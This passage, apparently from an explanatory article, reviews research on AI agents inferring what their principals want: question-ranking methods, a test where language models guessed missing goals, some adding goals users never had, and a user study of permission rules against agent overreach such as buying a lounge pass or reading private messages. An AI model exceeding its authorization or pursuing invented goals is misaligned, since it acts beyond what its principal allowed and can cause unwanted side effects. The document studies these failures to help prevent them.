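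An extension relaxes the assumption that the principal plans perfectly. The agent considers every policy she has a reasonable chance of choosing and treats a state as possibly forbidden if any of those policies avoids it. This makes the lists longer, and the agent will probably have to ask more questions.

The agent can save her some time by ordering its questions well. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's earlier method for goals, the agent looks for wishes that would explain why the plan she suggested is longer than necessary. Suppose her plan for tea has four steps, including fetching and climbing a ladder, and the shortest plan she could have given has two. If she wants good leaves from the top of the cupboard, she needs at least four steps, so that wish explains the ladder. The method gives it a weight of e⁰ = 1, compared with e⁻² = 0.14 for a wish that two steps would have satisfied. The agent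 combines these weights with how much each answer would reveal about whether the task is possible, and asks the most valuable questions first.

### Language models that answer instead of asking

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can do this kind of reasoning themselves. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. In each problem, the robot's goal was missing one to five of the facts the human wanted, and the human had false beliefs about the starting state. The language model was given both versions of the problem, the robot's incomplete goal and the plan the human expected, and had to name the full goal.

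None of the models asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence about how they would treat an ordinary request, because the prompts included an instruction to name the goal, which gave the models little reason to ask. In AuthorizationBench, agents that could consult a simulated user did so in about a third of runs, though often too late.

Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to write questions, had another model answer them, and asked for the goal again. An answer counted as correct only if it included every fact in the goal and nothing else. These are the shares of correct answers for the two models that completed most of the problems, using the first of two wordings:

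| Domain | Gemma-4-26B: before, after | Qwen3.5-27B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13%, 42% | 19%, 27% |
| Childsnack | 20%, 18% | 24%, 13% |
| Driverlog | 31%, 32% | 39%, 31% |
| Rovers | 22%, 21% | 52%, 37% |
| Satellite | 4%, 8% | 12%, 11% |

With the second wording, Gemma improved in all five domains, reaching 47 per cent in Blocksworld, while Qwen improved in three and got worse in two. One reason for the losses is that the models started adding goals the human did not have. With the first wording, Qwen did this in 11 per cent of its answers before the questions and 36 per cent after them. The scoring is strict about added goals. A person who gets more than she wanted may still be satisfied, but an agent that pursues invented goals can also cause new side effects.

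DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B played the human in this experiment and knew the full goal. It often recited the goal, leaving the other model little to infer. At other times it made false statements, such as "The goal list provided in the problem file is exhaustive." A real person would probably recite less and might make different mistakes, so these results could be too high or too low. All the models were fairly small open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

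Asking took little effort in this test, with Gemma averaging two questions per problem and Qwen four. But a good question does not help much if the model misreads the answer. Even when the other party knew everything, most final answers were wrong.

### Rules that people write in advance

A principal could avoid many questions by deciding in advance what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

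One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had screened the actions and passed ten of them to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approves everything | Model screens first | Writes own rules |
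|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They blocked statistically significantly less than the group that approved everything, but their difference from the screened group was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, but the original randomised sample showed a similar pattern.

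The rules participants set explain part of this. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and they then approved most of what it proposed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the study that the agent should never take such an action but then set the rule to "ask". Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases.

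The approval rates in the last row are not quite comparable, because people who chose "never" did not see those prompts, and those who did may have been more willing to approve. That cannot explain the whole difference, since users in the rules group approved 54 per cent of all overreaching actions, even counting those that "never" rules blocked, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. The study does not show why, but people who had written rules may have assumed that anything still reaching them was probably fine.

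Some of these approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a prompt to call the airport and confirm the flight said yes, as did 30 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action. The call was outside the task, but many travellers would be glad of it. Yan measured whether the agent stayed within its authorization scope, not whether it served its principal. Also, nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

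Permission rules can limit harm from both mechanisms, because they restrict actions regardless of why the agent takes them. But a broad category may contain both the action the principal wants and the one she would regret. If the disk owner chose "never" for deletion, she would keep her archive, but the old logs would also remain and her disk would stay full. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

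The rules saved less attention than you would expect from the number of prompts. Participants spent about nine seconds on each prompt and about half a minute writing their rules, so the total time was not reliably shorter than approving everything. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use.

Someone also has to decide which category each action belongs to. In the study, Yan assigned the categories by hand. In a separate test, a language model classified tools from their descriptions, and a "never" rule based on its labels missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11 per cent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

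Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on what a user repeatedly approves, such as allowing messages to one colleague. The software would again be inferring what the user wants from her behaviour, so it would need a theory of why she keeps pressing "allow". She may trust the colleague, or she may have stopped reading the prompts.
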